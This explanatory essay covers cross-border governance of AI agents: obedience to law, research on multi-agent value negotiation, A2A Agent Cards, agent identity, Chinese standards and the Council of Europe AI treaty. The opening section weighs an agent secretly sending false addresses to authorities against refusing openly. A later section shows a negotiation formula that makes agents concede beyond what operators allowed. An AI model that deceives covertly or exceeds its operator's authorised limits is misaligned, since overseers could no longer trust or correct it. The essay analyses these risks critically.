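The most serious objection to building obedience to law into agents is that they would obey repressive governments too. Suppose a government orders all logistics agents to report parcels addressed to members of a banned religious group. The carrier's agent could comply easily, since it has every name and address. Repressive governments have always needed people to carry out their orders, and some of those people refuse or look away, but an agent that always obeyed would do neither.

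Kolt and colleagues accept the objection for extreme cases, writing that a robustly aligned system clearly wouldn't follow laws that support genocide, slavery or racial discrimination. They are less sure about a tax law that mainly harms a minority with little political power. They also warn that if AI systems choose which laws to follow, the law may no longer apply equally to everyone. In practice, the developer would make much of the choice, so a company in San Francisco could end up deciding which Indonesian tax laws should be followed.

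Agents could follow international human rights where a national law violates them. This would work well for the banned religious group, because the main human-rights treaties protect freedom of religion. It would be less useful for the tax law, because the treaties are broad and states dispute what they require. States also haven't all accepted the same treaties. China has signed but not ratified the main one on civil and political rights, and the United States has done the same with the one on economic and social rights.

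Kolt and colleagues also describe legal alignment as a minimum. Developers can give an agent other values, which may stop it from doing what the law allows or even requires. Legal systems themselves excuse some disobedience. For example, a court may excuse a driver who speeds to reach a hospital. De Vos and colleagues list an agent's limited freedom to violate a policy and conflicts due to jurisdiction among the important concerns for designers of such systems.

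How the agent disobeys also matters. The carrier's agent could refuse to send the report and tell its operator why, or it could secretly send false addresses. False addresses might protect more people, but an operator couldn't trust an agent that deceives the authorities whenever it judges a law unjust, because its judgement may be wrong. An open refusal is easier to defend and to correct. The police may still arrest the carrier's local staff over the missing reports, so the agent should alert the carrier's managers before the first report is due, to give them time to protect their employees or stop doing business in the country.

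## How agents could negotiate between different values

The two firms' agents may disagree about whether the Shenzhen supplier should disclose the cracked housings in its earlier batch, even if the law doesn't require it to. The purchasing agent may expect sellers to disclose every known fault, while the sales agent may consider it enough to answer a buyer's questions truthfully. Some researchers want agents to negotiate a common position on such questions, while others would settle for rules that let agents trade despite disagreeing.

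### Training an agent on a country's survey answers

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Game-Theoretic Negotiation Framework for Cross-Cultural Consensus in LLMs*, built agents for eight countries and had them negotiate in pairs. They didn't rely on a developer's nationality to give the agents their values. Evidence is mixed on whether models reflect the values of their developers' countries. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) found that they do, while *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) reported that American values persist in Chinese models.

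All eight agents began as copies of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers chose one country for each of eight cultural regions: China, Denmark, Iraq, Mexico, Russia, Spain, Thailand and the United States. They then used each country's answers to the World Values Survey to produce training examples in the same proportions:

examples for an answer = share of people who gave it × examples per question, rounded

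For instance, with ten examples per question, an answer that 70 percent of people gave would get seven examples, one that 26 percent gave would get three, and one that 4 percent gave would get none. A language model expanded each answer into a few paragraphs of argument and checked that the values hadn't changed. This produced about 150,000 examples across the eight countries.

### What happens in a round

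The researchers collected 457 questions on which cultures sharply disagree, such as whether parents should fully control their children's education, careers and relationships. An agent's position on a question is a set of guidelines, which are short principles with reasons attached. Each guideline has a weight, and an agent's weights add up to 1. A round goes as follows:

1. A program scores every pairing of one agent's guidelines with the other's.
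2. It looks for equilibrium weights by adjusting each agent's weights in turn, in whatever direction raises that agent's score, until they stop changing.
3. It puts the weights into words, because language models interpret raw numbers unreliably, and each agent states its position.
4. Each agent looks for weaknesses and gaps in the other's position and writes several new guidelines.
5. Each agent adds its highest-scoring new guideline if that improves its score.

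The negotiation ends when neither agent adds anything. Game-playing AI uses the same general method, called Policy-Space Response Oracles, for games with too many strategies to list in advance.

The score for a guideline has three parts:

U = 5 × Consistency + 5 × Acceptance + 2 × Novelty

Consistency is the guideline's similarity to the agent's own opening guideline. Acceptance is its weighted average similarity to the other agent's guidelines. Novelty is 1 minus its similarity to the closest guideline the agent has already proposed, so an exact repeat scores 0. To measure similarity, a program converts each guideline into a list of numbers and compares the lists. A score of 1 means the program detects no difference. Such programs can rate a sentence and its negation as similar, because the two share most of their words.

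### The cracked housings, with invented numbers

Suppose the purchasing agent opens with the guideline "disclose every known fault" and the sales agent with "answer questions truthfully". These guidelines have a similarity of 0.4. A compromise, "disclose faults that affect use", has a similarity of 0.8 to each.

| Sales agent's choice | Consistency | Acceptance | Novelty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
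| Repeat its opening guideline | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 7.0 |
| Adopt the buyer's guideline | 0.4 | 1 | 0.6 | 8.2 |
| Propose the compromise | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 8.4 |

The sales agent proposes the compromise. The purchasing agent's numbers are the same, so it does too.

The program now looks for an equilibrium. If the purchasing agent keeps its opening guideline, the sales agent gets 8.4 from the compromise and 7 from its own opening guideline. If the purchasing agent switches to the compromise, the sales agent gets 9.4 from the compromise and 9 from its opening guideline. The compromise is better for each agent whatever the other does, so each chooses it with certainty.

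To prevent extreme weights, the program then moves them towards an even split. With n guidelines and a smoothing factor λ between 0 and 1,

new weight = λ/n + (1 − λ) × old weight

If λ is ½, the compromise ends up with a weight of 0.75 and the opening guideline with 0.25. The sales agent would therefore still announce some support for a guideline that had no weight at equilibrium.

### How Zhang and colleagues scored the results

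Zhang and colleagues compared their method with two simpler ones. In "consultancy", each agent answers and then revises its answer with the other culture in mind. In "debate", the agents argue for several rounds and stop if they endorse each other's position.

One measure of success uses perplexity, which is how surprising a model finds a text. A model that gave every word a probability of 1 in 20 would have a perplexity of 20. The researchers measured how surprising each agent found the other's answer and took the difference:

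gap = |A's perplexity for B's answer − B's perplexity for A's answer|

A topic counts as a success if this gap is smaller at the end than at the start. For the other measure, each answer is rated as for, against or neutral on ten basic values, such as tradition and achievement. The measure is the share of these ratings that stayed the same through the negotiation.

| Measure | Negotiation | The two simpler methods |
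|---|---|---|
| Topics where the gap shrank, all pairs | 83.9% | 38.9% and 41.0% |
| Topics where the gap shrank, US and China | 77.2% | 18.9% and 22.5% |
| Value ratings that stayed the same, all pairs | 56.4% | 50.0% and 50.0% |

The improvement in the first two rows is large, but the measure is flawed because it can improve even when each agent gets worse at predicting the other's answer. For example, if the two perplexities rise from 12 and 20 to 30 and 31, the gap falls from 8 to 1, which counts as a success.

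The third row shows a less impressive result. The agents' ratings changed on more than four of the ten values on average, even though the method is supposed to protect core principles. For Spain and Thailand, both simpler methods preserved slightly more. The researchers tested only seven of the 28 possible pairs of countries, and the agents had no operators or orders at stake.

### Debate between different models

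*Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (Ki, Rudinger and colleagues, 2025) paired models with different language backgrounds. The seven models were small and open-weight, and included the mainly English Llama 3, the Korean-English EXAONE 3 and the Chinese-English Yi 1.5. They read short stories about etiquette in 75 countries, each with the relevant local rule, and decided whether the characters had followed the rule, broken it or done neither. Both models in a pair answered, commented on each other's answers and answered again. If they still disagreed, a larger model, Gemma 2 27B, decided.

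The small models averaged about 67 percent correct alone and 76 percent after debate. Debate also slightly reduced the differences in accuracy between cultural regions. But Gemma 2 27B got 79 percent by itself, beating 19 of the 21 pairs, so an operator that could run the larger model would gain little from having smaller ones debate.

Debate between these models is also easier than a negotiation over values, because both models are given the local rule and the test has an answer key. Two agents that disagree about the cracked housings have no shared rule or answer key to refer to.

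*Mitigating Cultural Bias in LLMs via Multi-Agent Cultural Debate* (Tan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested a method in which one model played five invented people, including an urban planner in Amsterdam and a student in Guangzhou. They answered questions without a single right answer, on topics such as food and festivals. Each answered separately, then revised their answer to "seek common ground while reserving differences", and a summary model combined the results. With GPT-4o and English questions, a panel of AI judges found 86 percent of the combined answers free of cultural bias, compared with 69 percent of GPT-4o's ordinary answers.

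However, when judge models assessed the same combined answers alone, one rated 99 percent of them unbiased and another rated 11 percent unbiased. In a separate test, a third round of discussion reduced the unbiased share from 80 to 64 percent. Tan and colleagues suspect that too much revision removes useful cultural detail.

The prompt also instructed the agents to turn details specific to one culture into general principles. Doing this can produce agreement by making answers vaguer. Everyone can accept "be considerate to your host", but a guest can't tell from it whether to take off their shoes.

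### Consensus or coexistence?

Zhang and colleagues want agents to agree on content. They draw on the philosopher John Rawls's idea of an "overlapping consensus", in which people with different world-views support the same political principles for their own reasons. Agreement has practical advantages because the sales agent must either mention the cracks or not, and a common rule would save the two firms from repeating the argument over every order.

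Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) argue in *Societal and technological progress* that agreement is the wrong goal. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, though they write in their own names. They reject the "Axiom of Rational Convergence", their name for the assumption that rational people would eventually agree on one ethics given enough time and information. They argue that deep disagreements have survived education and debate, and that trying to build one set of values into AI could become coercive.

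The philosopher Richard Rorty compared moral progress to sewing a large patchwork quilt. In this image, communities are the patches, and conventions and institutions are the stitches that hold them together. For example, drivers of different religions can obey the same traffic lights.

Leibo and colleagues also distinguish "thin" moral principles, such as abstract fairness, from the "thick", locally detailed moralities of particular communities. Both firms in the Shenzhen order probably favour honest dealing, but they may still disagree about what information an honest seller must volunteer.

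From this they derive four principles for designing AI systems:

- Give systems information about where they are and whom they are dealing with.
- Let communities adapt the systems they use.
- Have systems keep learning from approval and disapproval.
- Divide authority over them among users, developers, platforms and regulators.

On the Singapore marketplace, this approach could be as simple as a box on the order form, where the seller either lists known faults in recent batches or ticks "not stated". If the seller ticks "not stated", the purchasing agent can ask for an inspection or a lower price. Neither firm has to change its view of honesty. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), an earlier and fuller account of these ideas, separates conventions of narrow scope, such as a family's, from generic ones among strangers, which would include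 the box.

Leibo and colleagues deny that this is relativism. They say that quilts have different patterns but all need solid stitching, and that researchers can rigorously study how societies manage conflict. This is a reasonable defence of the method, but it doesn't help people whose own community treats them badly. Communities would adapt AI systems only within "broader societal constraints", and it is unclear who would set these for both Germany and China. The courts and legislatures that Leibo and colleagues give as examples mostly work inside one country.

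Coexistence also requires some agreement, because both firms have to accept the form. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that procedures protecting pluralism often depend on widely held norms, and that these norms belong to particular political systems. The two positions therefore differ mainly over how much agents need to agree on.

### Does an agent represent its country?

A regional agent may exaggerate or misrepresent its region's values. Zhang and colleagues gave theirs a questionnaire developed by the social psychologist Geert Hofstede, which is meant to score countries from 0 to 100. The Danish agent scored −61.6 for acceptance of hierarchy, which exaggerates a real tendency, since Danes do score low on this. The Russian agent scored 0, although Hofstede's own figure for Russia is 93. The questionnaire may partly explain these results, because survey scores for models are unstable, as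 described earlier. The training may also have contributed, because the prompt for writing the training examples called for "zero neutralization or moderation" of each cultural stance, although a later step checked for exaggeration.

Disagreement within a country also tends to disappear. The training examples preserve some of it because they follow the survey's proportions. But in the published negotiation about parents' control over their children, the Iraqi agent opened with a single guideline, "Respect Family Decisions", at a weight of 1. This left out the view of Iraqis who want their children to choose their own careers. The agent also represented the whole "African-Islamic" region. Tan and colleagues go further and reduce each culture to one invented person.

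Coexistence reduces both problems because nobody has to calculate a national view of faulty housings. But if a community adapts an agent to its norms, someone still has to decide what those norms are, and dissenters may be overruled there too.

In ordinary trade, the sales agent acts for one supplier, which can tell it what to disclose. Operators can therefore mostly rely on the supplier's instructions, which are a better guide than a survey of Chinese values.

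### Who gives way?

Zhang and colleagues say their method guarantees fairness in theory because it ends in an equilibrium, but an equilibrium can favour one side, as "both follow H" did in the earlier marketplace game. Their plot of outcomes for the United States and Thailand is better evidence. It shows that debate moved towards the American position, while their method stayed near the middle.

The published examples are less balanced. In the negotiation about parents, the American agent's weight on personal autonomy fell from 1 to 0.75 and then 0.67. The program described the first drop as a concession, but the agent may never have changed its position. If λ were ½, smoothing alone would produce both figures for an agent that put all its weight on its opening guideline in every round, first with two guidelines and then with three. The Iraqi agent's weight on family decisions fell to 0.23,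 which is lower than smoothing alone would take it.

In another example, the question was whether leaders should publicly criticise a country's immigration policies when these affect their own citizens. In the debate, both agents settled on yes, the American agent's opening answer, and the researchers called this value dominance. With the researchers' own method, both agents settled on no. This was close to the Iraqi agent's opening position, but the researchers called the result fair.

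An agent from a poorer country could still be the stronger party in a negotiation. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, had pairs of American models decide who was to blame in 1,000 everyday disputes from Reddit. When GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash answered at the same time, GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict in 0.6 percent of disputes and Gemini in 41.2 percent. When the models took turns, GPT-4.1 conformed much more. A firm could therefore gain an advantage by choosing a model that rarely changes its verdict, or by controlling who speaks first.

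A convention can also favour the stronger side. Leibo and colleagues want several centres of authority so that none can dominate, but they note that social stability can rest on coercion or habit. The marketplace's form might last for years because small suppliers have nowhere else to sell.

### Concessions that the operator never authorised

Suppose the supplier's managers have barred everyone from discussing past faults before a legal review. The sales agent in the invented negotiation would still agree to disclose some faults, because the compromise scores 8.4, its opening position scores only 7, and the formula has no term for what the managers have allowed.

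It even rewards complete surrender. Let s be the similarity between the two opening guidelines. Repeating its own guideline gives an agent 5 + 5s, while adopting the other's gives it

5s + 5 + 2(1 − s)

Surrendering therefore scores higher by 2(1 − s) whenever the two guidelines differ, because the novelty term rewards an agent for saying something new even if it is the other side's position. Zhang and colleagues instruct their agents not to violate their own values, but an instruction to a language model is weak protection for a company's money.

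An operator could instead have ordinary software delete every unauthorised option before the agent scores the rest. If no acceptable option remains, the agent asks its managers. The managers would also need to approve a convention such as the form, because it could commit the supplier to reporting faults on every future order.

### Legal duties are outside the negotiation

Managers can change the limits they set, but not a law. The table shows who can give way on different matters in the Shenzhen order, assuming the law leaves the first matter to the supplier.

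| Matter | Who can give way |
|---|---|
| Mentioning faults in earlier batches | The supplier |
| Delivery date, or who bears the risk at sea | Both firms, by contract |
| Sending an engineer's name abroad, if the law requires consent | The engineer |
| The carrier's US sanctions check | Nobody in the deal |

Authorised agents can negotiate the issues in the first two rows. In the third, the agents can ask the engineer for consent, but they can't give it for her. In the last, only the US authorities could permit a transaction that the sanctions forbid.

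Zhang and colleagues' method can't represent such a duty as a guideline. With λ at ½ and two guidelines, smoothing limits any weight to 0.75, and the limit falls as the agents add more guidelines. A weight of 0.75 makes no sense for a sanctions check, because the carrier either runs the check or breaks the law. The agents may therefore bargain only over courses of action in J, the lawful set defined earlier.

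An agent also has to know which of its rules are duties. Leibo and colleagues argue that people often can't tell from inside their own culture which rules are essential and which are "silly", because breaking either kind brings the same disapproval. A model trained on what people write could easily have the same trouble. If the sales agent says it is legally barred from discussing the cracks, it should have to name the law so that the Stuttgart firm's lawyers can check the claim.

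## Shared standards and agreements between governments

If the sales agent names a law, the Stuttgart firm's lawyers can look it up. They can't look up whose agent it is, or whether the supplier allows it to sell 4,000 housings. Before the purchasing agent can sensibly trust a stranger, it needs several pieces of information about the other agent:

- Its identity, which shows whether this is the agent that sold the last batch.
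- Its operator, whom the pump maker can complain to or sue.
- Its permissions, such as the largest order it may accept.
- Its capabilities, such as whether it can quote in euros.
- A record of its actions, from which the firms can later establish who agreed to what.

An agent can have one of these without the others. In the Chinese identity system described earlier, for example, an agent has a stable identity while its operator stays anonymous. A record is of little use as evidence without an identity that ties each log entry to the agent that made it.

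### An Agent Card, field by field

Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open protocol that Google published in April 2025. Agents from different developers use it to find one another, exchange messages and hand over tasks. *A2A agent card*, a page by the website-auditing company Lumar, lists Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Google as running A2A in their products.

An agent that uses A2A publishes an Agent Card, a file in a fixed place on a website. Other programs read the card before they contact the agent. The table explains the fields listed in specification.website's *A2A agent cards*, using an invented card for the sales agent.

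| Field | In the sales agent's card | What the pump maker can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "Housings Sales" | Very little, since anyone can use the name |
| Description | "Sells cast aluminium housings" | Whatever the supplier chose to write |
| Version | 2.3 | Whether the agent has changed since the last order |
| Supported interfaces | An address, a transport format and a protocol version | Where to send messages, but not which country the operator is in |
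| Capabilities | Streams its replies; supports one extension | Technical features and additions to the protocol |
| Default input and output modes | Text and structured data | Which formats the agent accepts and returns |
| Skills | "Quote a price", "accept an order" | What the agent can probably do |
| Provider (optional) | A company name and website | Who claims to offer the agent, possibly its developer and not its operator |
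| Security schemes (optional) | A login with the permission "orders:write" | What a caller has to present |
| Documentation link (optional) | The supplier's help pages | Perhaps the terms of sale |
| Signatures (optional) | One digital signature | Whether anyone has altered the card since the key's holder signed it |
| Icon link (optional) | A logo | Nothing |

In a sample card in Tyk's *A2A protocol*, a travel agent's security field lists the permissions "flights:read" and "flights:write". A caller needs these before the travel agent will serve it. They are not the limits that the operator has set for its own agent, and the card has no field for those. The purchasing agent can therefore find out how to log in, but not whether the supplier lets the sales agent accept an order for 42,400 dollars. The card's list of skills doesn't show this either, since Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* describes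 skills as things the agent is likely to succeed at.

A2A has no field for past actions. It also follows a principle that the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* calls "opaque execution", under which agents work together without sharing their thoughts, plans or tools. Companies have good reason to want this, because a buyer that could read the sales agent's notes would find the supplier's lowest price. But it leaves each firm with only its own log, and the two logs may not match.

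Kurtz and Krawiecka add that when one agent delegates work to another through A2A, nobody can verify cryptographically who is accountable for it. As a remedy, they describe a system that records each delegation as a separate, verifiable link. If the carrier's agent had passed the booking to a helper agent, an auditor could follow these links back to the carrier.

The format is still changing. Version 1.0 moved the agent's address from its own field into the list of interfaces, according to Docs.rs' *a2a-protocol-types 0.5.0*, the documentation of an independent implementation. Google Cloud has a reference page for the older layout. A purchasing agent written only for that layout could find the sales agent's card but fail to find the address in it.

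### Where the law could go, and who would check it

A2A has no standard field for governing law or legal limits. The supplier could mention these in the agent's description or link to its terms from the documentation field, but an extension would suit them better. An extension is an addition to the protocol that an agent declares under its capabilities. Each extension has a unique identifier, and a developer can mark it as required, so that other agents must support it before they interact with that agent.

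A hypothetical legal extension for the sales agent might state that the operator is a company registered in Shenzhen, that Singapore law governs the contract, that the agent may accept orders of up to 50,000 dollars, and that Chinese law forbids it to send employees' names abroad without consent. The supplier probably wouldn't want every visitor to see that order limit, so it could put the limit on the extended card that A2A allows, which only authenticated partners can see.

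Checking these statements is much harder than writing them down. A card with a perfectly valid signature can still contain false information.

| Statement in the extension | Who could confirm it |
|---|---|
| The operator is a Shenzhen company | The Chinese company register |
| The agent may accept orders of up to 50,000 dollars | The supplier, by signing the statement with a key that provably belongs to the company |
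| Singapore law governs the contract | Anyone who reads the contract, though a court may also apply another country's mandatory rules |
| Chinese law forbids sending the names | A Chinese court or authority |

The last statement matters most for a conflict of duties, but it can't be checked in a register, and a lawyer can only give an opinion on it. The supplier may also overstate its duties to get better terms. A marketplace could require such an extension, insist that it cite the statute, and suspend operators that make claims they can't support. On the open internet, nobody has that power over both agents.

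### Why a shared message format doesn't create shared duties

Suppose both agents support A2A and the legal extension correctly, and the purchasing agent reads that the supplier may not send names abroad. The supplier still has that duty, and the pump maker doesn't take it on. If German law required the names, the deal would be unlawful even if both agents fully understood the problem. In the terms of the earlier test, better messages can help agents find a course of action already in J, but they can't add one.

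Passports are a useful comparison. Border officers almost anywhere can scan a passport because states agreed on a common machine-readable layout. Each country still decides whether the traveller may enter.

Duties come from laws, contracts or the rules of an organisation that people have joined. A developer who downloads an open protocol has promised nothing to its other users. In *Governance by Design*, Ruan (2026) finds a similar gap in OpenClaw, a popular open-source framework for agents that act on the internet. Ruan divides governance into 64 yes-or-no items and finds public evidence of at most 19 percent of them. Most of what exists is technical infrastructure. Ruan reports the same pattern in protocols such as A2A.

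The percentage depends heavily on the checklist, which Ruan derives from the work of the sociologist Talcott Parsons. One of its categories, "kinship and socialization", is probably unnecessary in a market for pump housings. The imbalance is still believable, because engineers can publish a message format without permission, while a rule needs somebody to enforce it.

### Who can issue an identity, and who can cancel it?

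*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government in August 2026, is the source of the earlier claim that no party has the standing to issue and revoke agent identities across an open population. Part of the reasoning is that a commercial platform can give identities to its own agents but gains nothing by giving them to anyone else's. People who run agents on their own computers have no issuer, and nobody can force them to find one.

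An agent without a fixed identity can cheat and come back under another name, or pose as many different agents at once. On Moltbook, a social network for agents, security researchers could identify only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents. A seller with 500 such identities could have them all recommend its housings.

An agent's credential is harder to cancel than to issue, because any number of strangers may accept it and the issuer has no reliable way to tell them all that it is no longer valid. Current decentralised systems deal with this by making credentials expire quickly. If a credential lasts a day, a thief can use it for a day at most. But a purchasing agent that runs for 90 days then needs 90 credentials, and it stops working if an outage at the issuer prevents renewal.

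The Gradient Institute's model for a solution is Let's Encrypt, a free, automated service that issues the certificates websites use for secure connections. It became nearly universal, and the institute suggests that a standards body with government funding might do the same for agents. The comparison is slightly generous, because Let's Encrypt checks that somebody controls a web address but not who they are. With an equivalent for agents, the pump maker would know that it had reached the right address, but not that a real supplier was behind it.

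The Australian claim is also limited to agents operating outside closed networks. Closed networks can already recognise agents. Mastercard launched a service in Australia in January 2026 that lets cardholders authorise an agent to buy things, and the shop and both banks can see that an agent made the purchase. The Singapore marketplace could likewise issue an identity to every agent it admits and cancel it within hours.

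An open population of agents doesn't necessarily need a single issuer of identity credentials. No world authority issues passports, yet most travellers have one, because states recognise one another's. Agents could also have many issuers if platforms and governments agreed on which ones to trust. This wouldn't cover agents whose operators prefer to stay unidentified, but a cautious firm could refuse to deal with them.

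### The Linux Foundation's work and China's

The Linux Foundation now hosts most of the open protocols that Western companies use for agents. Its Agentic AI Foundation looks after several projects, including the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools and data. A2A is a separate Linux Foundation project, according to MCPowered's *agentic ai foundation*, and the developers who maintain these protocols still make the day-to-day technical decisions.

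China's plans give the state a larger role. The Implementation Opinions of May 2026, in the translation by Geopolitechs, call for promoting standards on "agent interoperability protocols" (AIP) and for exploring registration platforms. The platforms would manage agents' digital identities, let people search for agents and hold declarations of what each agent can do. They would also support queries about an agent's developer, deployment, protocols and compliance certificates. The certificates would be useful to the Stuttgart firm, and an Agent Card has no standard field for them. The Opinions also propose using IPv6, the newer system of internet addresses, to improve direct communication between agents.

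At a meeting in Beijing on 21 July 2026, officials presented seven national standards on connecting agents, the GB/Z 185-2026 series. The standards cover overall architecture, identity codes, identity management, capability descriptions, discovery across domains, collaboration and the use of tools (Lin and Zhang, *China unveils first national standard system for AI agent interconnection*, 2026). More than 2,000 agents in key industries received identity codes at the meeting. The standards are guidance, so a company can ignore them without breaking the law (經濟通, *智能體互聯國家標準應用推進，首批智能體身份碼完成發放*, 2026). Chinese reports call the series the world's first systematic set of standards for connecting agents. That claim depends on what counts as systematic, since the A2A protocol had already been public for 15 months.

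| | Linux Foundation | China |
|---|---|---|
| Main standards | A2A and MCP | AIP standards, including the GB/Z 185-2026 series on agent interconnection |
| Who sets the direction | Member companies and volunteer or employed developers | Ministries, state research institutes and companies |
| How an agent becomes known | Its operator publishes a card, with or without a signature | It receives an identity code, and may later appear in a registry |
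| Legal force | None | Guidance so far, with mandatory standards planned in some sectors |

The memberships of these two groups overlap, so they are not separate American and Chinese camps. TelecomTV's *Linux Foundation announces the formation of the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF)* lists eight top-tier members, all American, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced in February that Huawei and Lenovo had joined one tier down. Alibaba had joined at the same tier by August, when the foundation had 247 members, according to the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New Members* (2026). Huawei and Alibaba also helped draft the Chinese industry's convention.

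### The Wuzhen convention

Twenty organisations, including Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent, Xiaomi, Baidu and Ant Group, issued the Self-Discipline Convention on AI Agent Development on 4 November 2026 at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology led them, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026). The academy belongs to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, one of the three bodies behind the May Opinions. 财经网's *中国信通院、腾讯、蚂蚁、阿里、抖音等共同起草发布智能体发展自律公约* (2026) describes the convention as carrying out the Opinions' instruction to strengthen industry self-discipline. The convention is formally voluntary, but a large Chinese company would find it hard to refuse without a good reason.

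The convention's eight measures cover trust systems, infrastructure for connecting agents, interoperability, security, governance, users' rights, industrial use and wider access to the technology. Zaobao's *华为腾讯等20机构发布AI代理自律公约 防范越权操作等风险* (2026) gives some details. Companies are to assess risks, monitor running agents and cut them off when they behave abnormally. Users keep final control over important matters, much as in the May Opinions. The convention also calls for agents of different companies to have common technical standards, open interfaces, and clear rules on who authorised a task and who is responsible for it.

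The convention covers interactions between agents, which few documents in this area do. If the drafters fill in the part on authorisation and responsibility, an agent from Alibaba and one from Tencent could have some of the same duties as well as the same message format. The companies say they will accept oversight by industry bodies and the public, but the press accounts mention no penalty for a company that breaks this promise.

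Its reach outside China is also doubtful. IT之家's *华为、阿里、腾讯、小米、百度、火山引擎等 20 家单位共同起草发布《智能体发展自律公约》* reports that the drafters welcome others from across the agent industry and want to help write international standards. But the convention commits companies to China's laws and to "public order and good morals", a phrase from Chinese law. A German firm would have trouble predicting what that phrase covers. The pump maker has promised nothing under the convention, and could at most ask whether the sales agent's developer has signed it.

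### If the two sets of standards became incompatible

Suppose a marketplace has 1,000 firms, of which 500 have agents that support only A2A, 300 have agents that support only a Chinese protocol, and 200 have agents that support both. Then 500 × 300 = 150,000 of the 499,500 possible pairs of firms, or about 30 percent, have no protocol in common. If 100 of the A2A-only firms added the Chinese protocol, the share would fall to about 24 percent.

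Software could translate most of the messages. A skill in an Agent Card and a capability description in the Chinese standards both list what an agent does, so converting one into the other shouldn't be difficult. Establishing trust is harder, because the software can copy a Chinese identity code into a German firm's system but can't give the firm a reason to trust the body that issued it. If that body later cancelled the code, the German firm might never find out.

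Large companies would probably support both protocols and pay for two registrations. A small supplier would pick one, most likely the one its biggest customers used. Firms that supported both could charge for passing orders between them. If the agents on each protocol developed their own conventions about dates, deposits and what counts as acceptance, these firms might also have the same trouble as the connecting agents in the naming-game networks.

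Geopolitechs compares this outcome to the splintering of the internet, and argues that the two sides would need at least some common ground on safety protocols, logs, permissions and risk controls. A complete split doesn't seem close, since Chinese companies sit in the Agentic AI Foundation, anyone may use A2A, and China has published its standards in English and plans Russian and Arabic versions. But the Opinions stress China's own frameworks, chips and operating systems. Lin and Zhang also report plans to promote China's standards in cooperation with ASEAN countries, so a supplier in Vietnam might be among the first to need both sets of standards.

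Agents can also be incompatible within a single country. The *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* framework focuses more on the risk that companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google will adopt different standards, or implement the same one differently. An agent from one American vendor could then fail to recognise an identity from another.

### Accepting another country's tests

Under mutual recognition, one authority accepts another's tests, certificates or approvals as its own. Governments have used it for ordinary products for decades. For example, a 1998 agreement between the EU and the United States covers telecommunications equipment. An approved laboratory in the exporting country tests the product against the importing country's rules, so the importer doesn't have to test it again.

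Mutual recognition lets one laboratory test an agent for several countries, which saves repeated work but leaves the countries' rules as different as before. Suppose a developer wants to sell an agent in five countries, and a laboratory charges 8,000 euros to set up its tests plus 3,000 euros for each country's requirements. Without mutual recognition, the developer would need five laboratories, at a cost of 5 × 11,000 = 55,000 euros. With it, one laboratory could do all the testing for 8,000 + 5 × 3,000 = 23,000 euros. The agent would still have to pass five sets of tests, and if two countries had opposite requirements, it could not pass both.

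Article 39 of the EU AI Act allows testing bodies from outside the EU to assess AI systems if their country has an agreement with the EU. This may have little effect on agents. Providers assess most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III themselves, and an AI agent that makes purchases is probably not high-risk, so there would be no official certificate for China to recognise.

The Chinese Opinions call for "mutual recognition of certification and testing results" for agents, in a passage about testing services that doesn't mention foreign authorities. China went further in July 2026, when the Cyberspace Administration presented a global initiative on trust and interoperability between agents at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. According to Sofokleous10's *Κίνα* (2026), the initiative calls on countries to recognise one another's standards, build shared infrastructure,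 ease the flow of data across borders while protecting the data better, and respect different models of governance. Dainik Hawk's *बुद्धिमान एजेंटों पर वैश्विक सहयोग बढ़ाने के लिए नई पहल जारी* (2026) gives a similar account. The initiative directly addresses how agents deal with one another, but it doesn't bind any government.

A binding agreement would cover only the countries that signed it and the tests it listed, and those tests have limits. A laboratory examines one version of an agent with one set of instructions, and the operator can change the instructions the next day. Agents that pass individually may also fail when they interact, like the simulated agents that followed impartial standards but almost never cooperated.

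### The Council of Europe's convention

In September 2024, the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened for signature a treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The treaty (CETS 225) is often called the first binding international agreement on AI, though it doesn't fully bind anyone yet.

The Council of Europe's AI treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from the Council's member states. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). In late October, the Overheid.nl treaty database entry *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* still showed no other ratification. The treaty needs at least four more, and because the EU isn't a member of the Council, at least three of those must come from member states.

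Twenty states and the EU have signed, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Canada and Switzerland. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) explains that under the general law of treaties, even before ratifying a treaty, a signatory must not defeat its object and purpose. The article draws on the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who calls the convention "expressive hard law". It has the form of binding law, but for now it mostly lets governments show what they support. Ratification can require a parliamentary vote or new legislation, and it would start a Conference of the Parties to interpret the treaty and monitor how states apply it. The Conference couldn't punish anyone, but it might gradually establish what states expect of one another, which some governments may not want soon.

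The treaty is weak on private companies. It applies directly to public authorities and those who act for them, but each party may choose whether to apply the treaty's principles to other private actors or address the risks in some other way. Norway has chosen to apply the principles, while Ukraine has chosen other measures. The EU says it will apply the principles through the AI Act, so the treaty should add little to what the Stuttgart firm already has to do.

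China and Singapore, the supplier's and marketplace's countries in the Shenzhen order, haven't signed the treaty. Its subject is also relevant to only part of the order. The treaty could matter to the engineer whose name is in the log, because her privacy is a human right, but a dispute over "FOB" or automatic settlement is ordinary commerce. Its stated purpose doesn't cover how one company's agent should treat another's.

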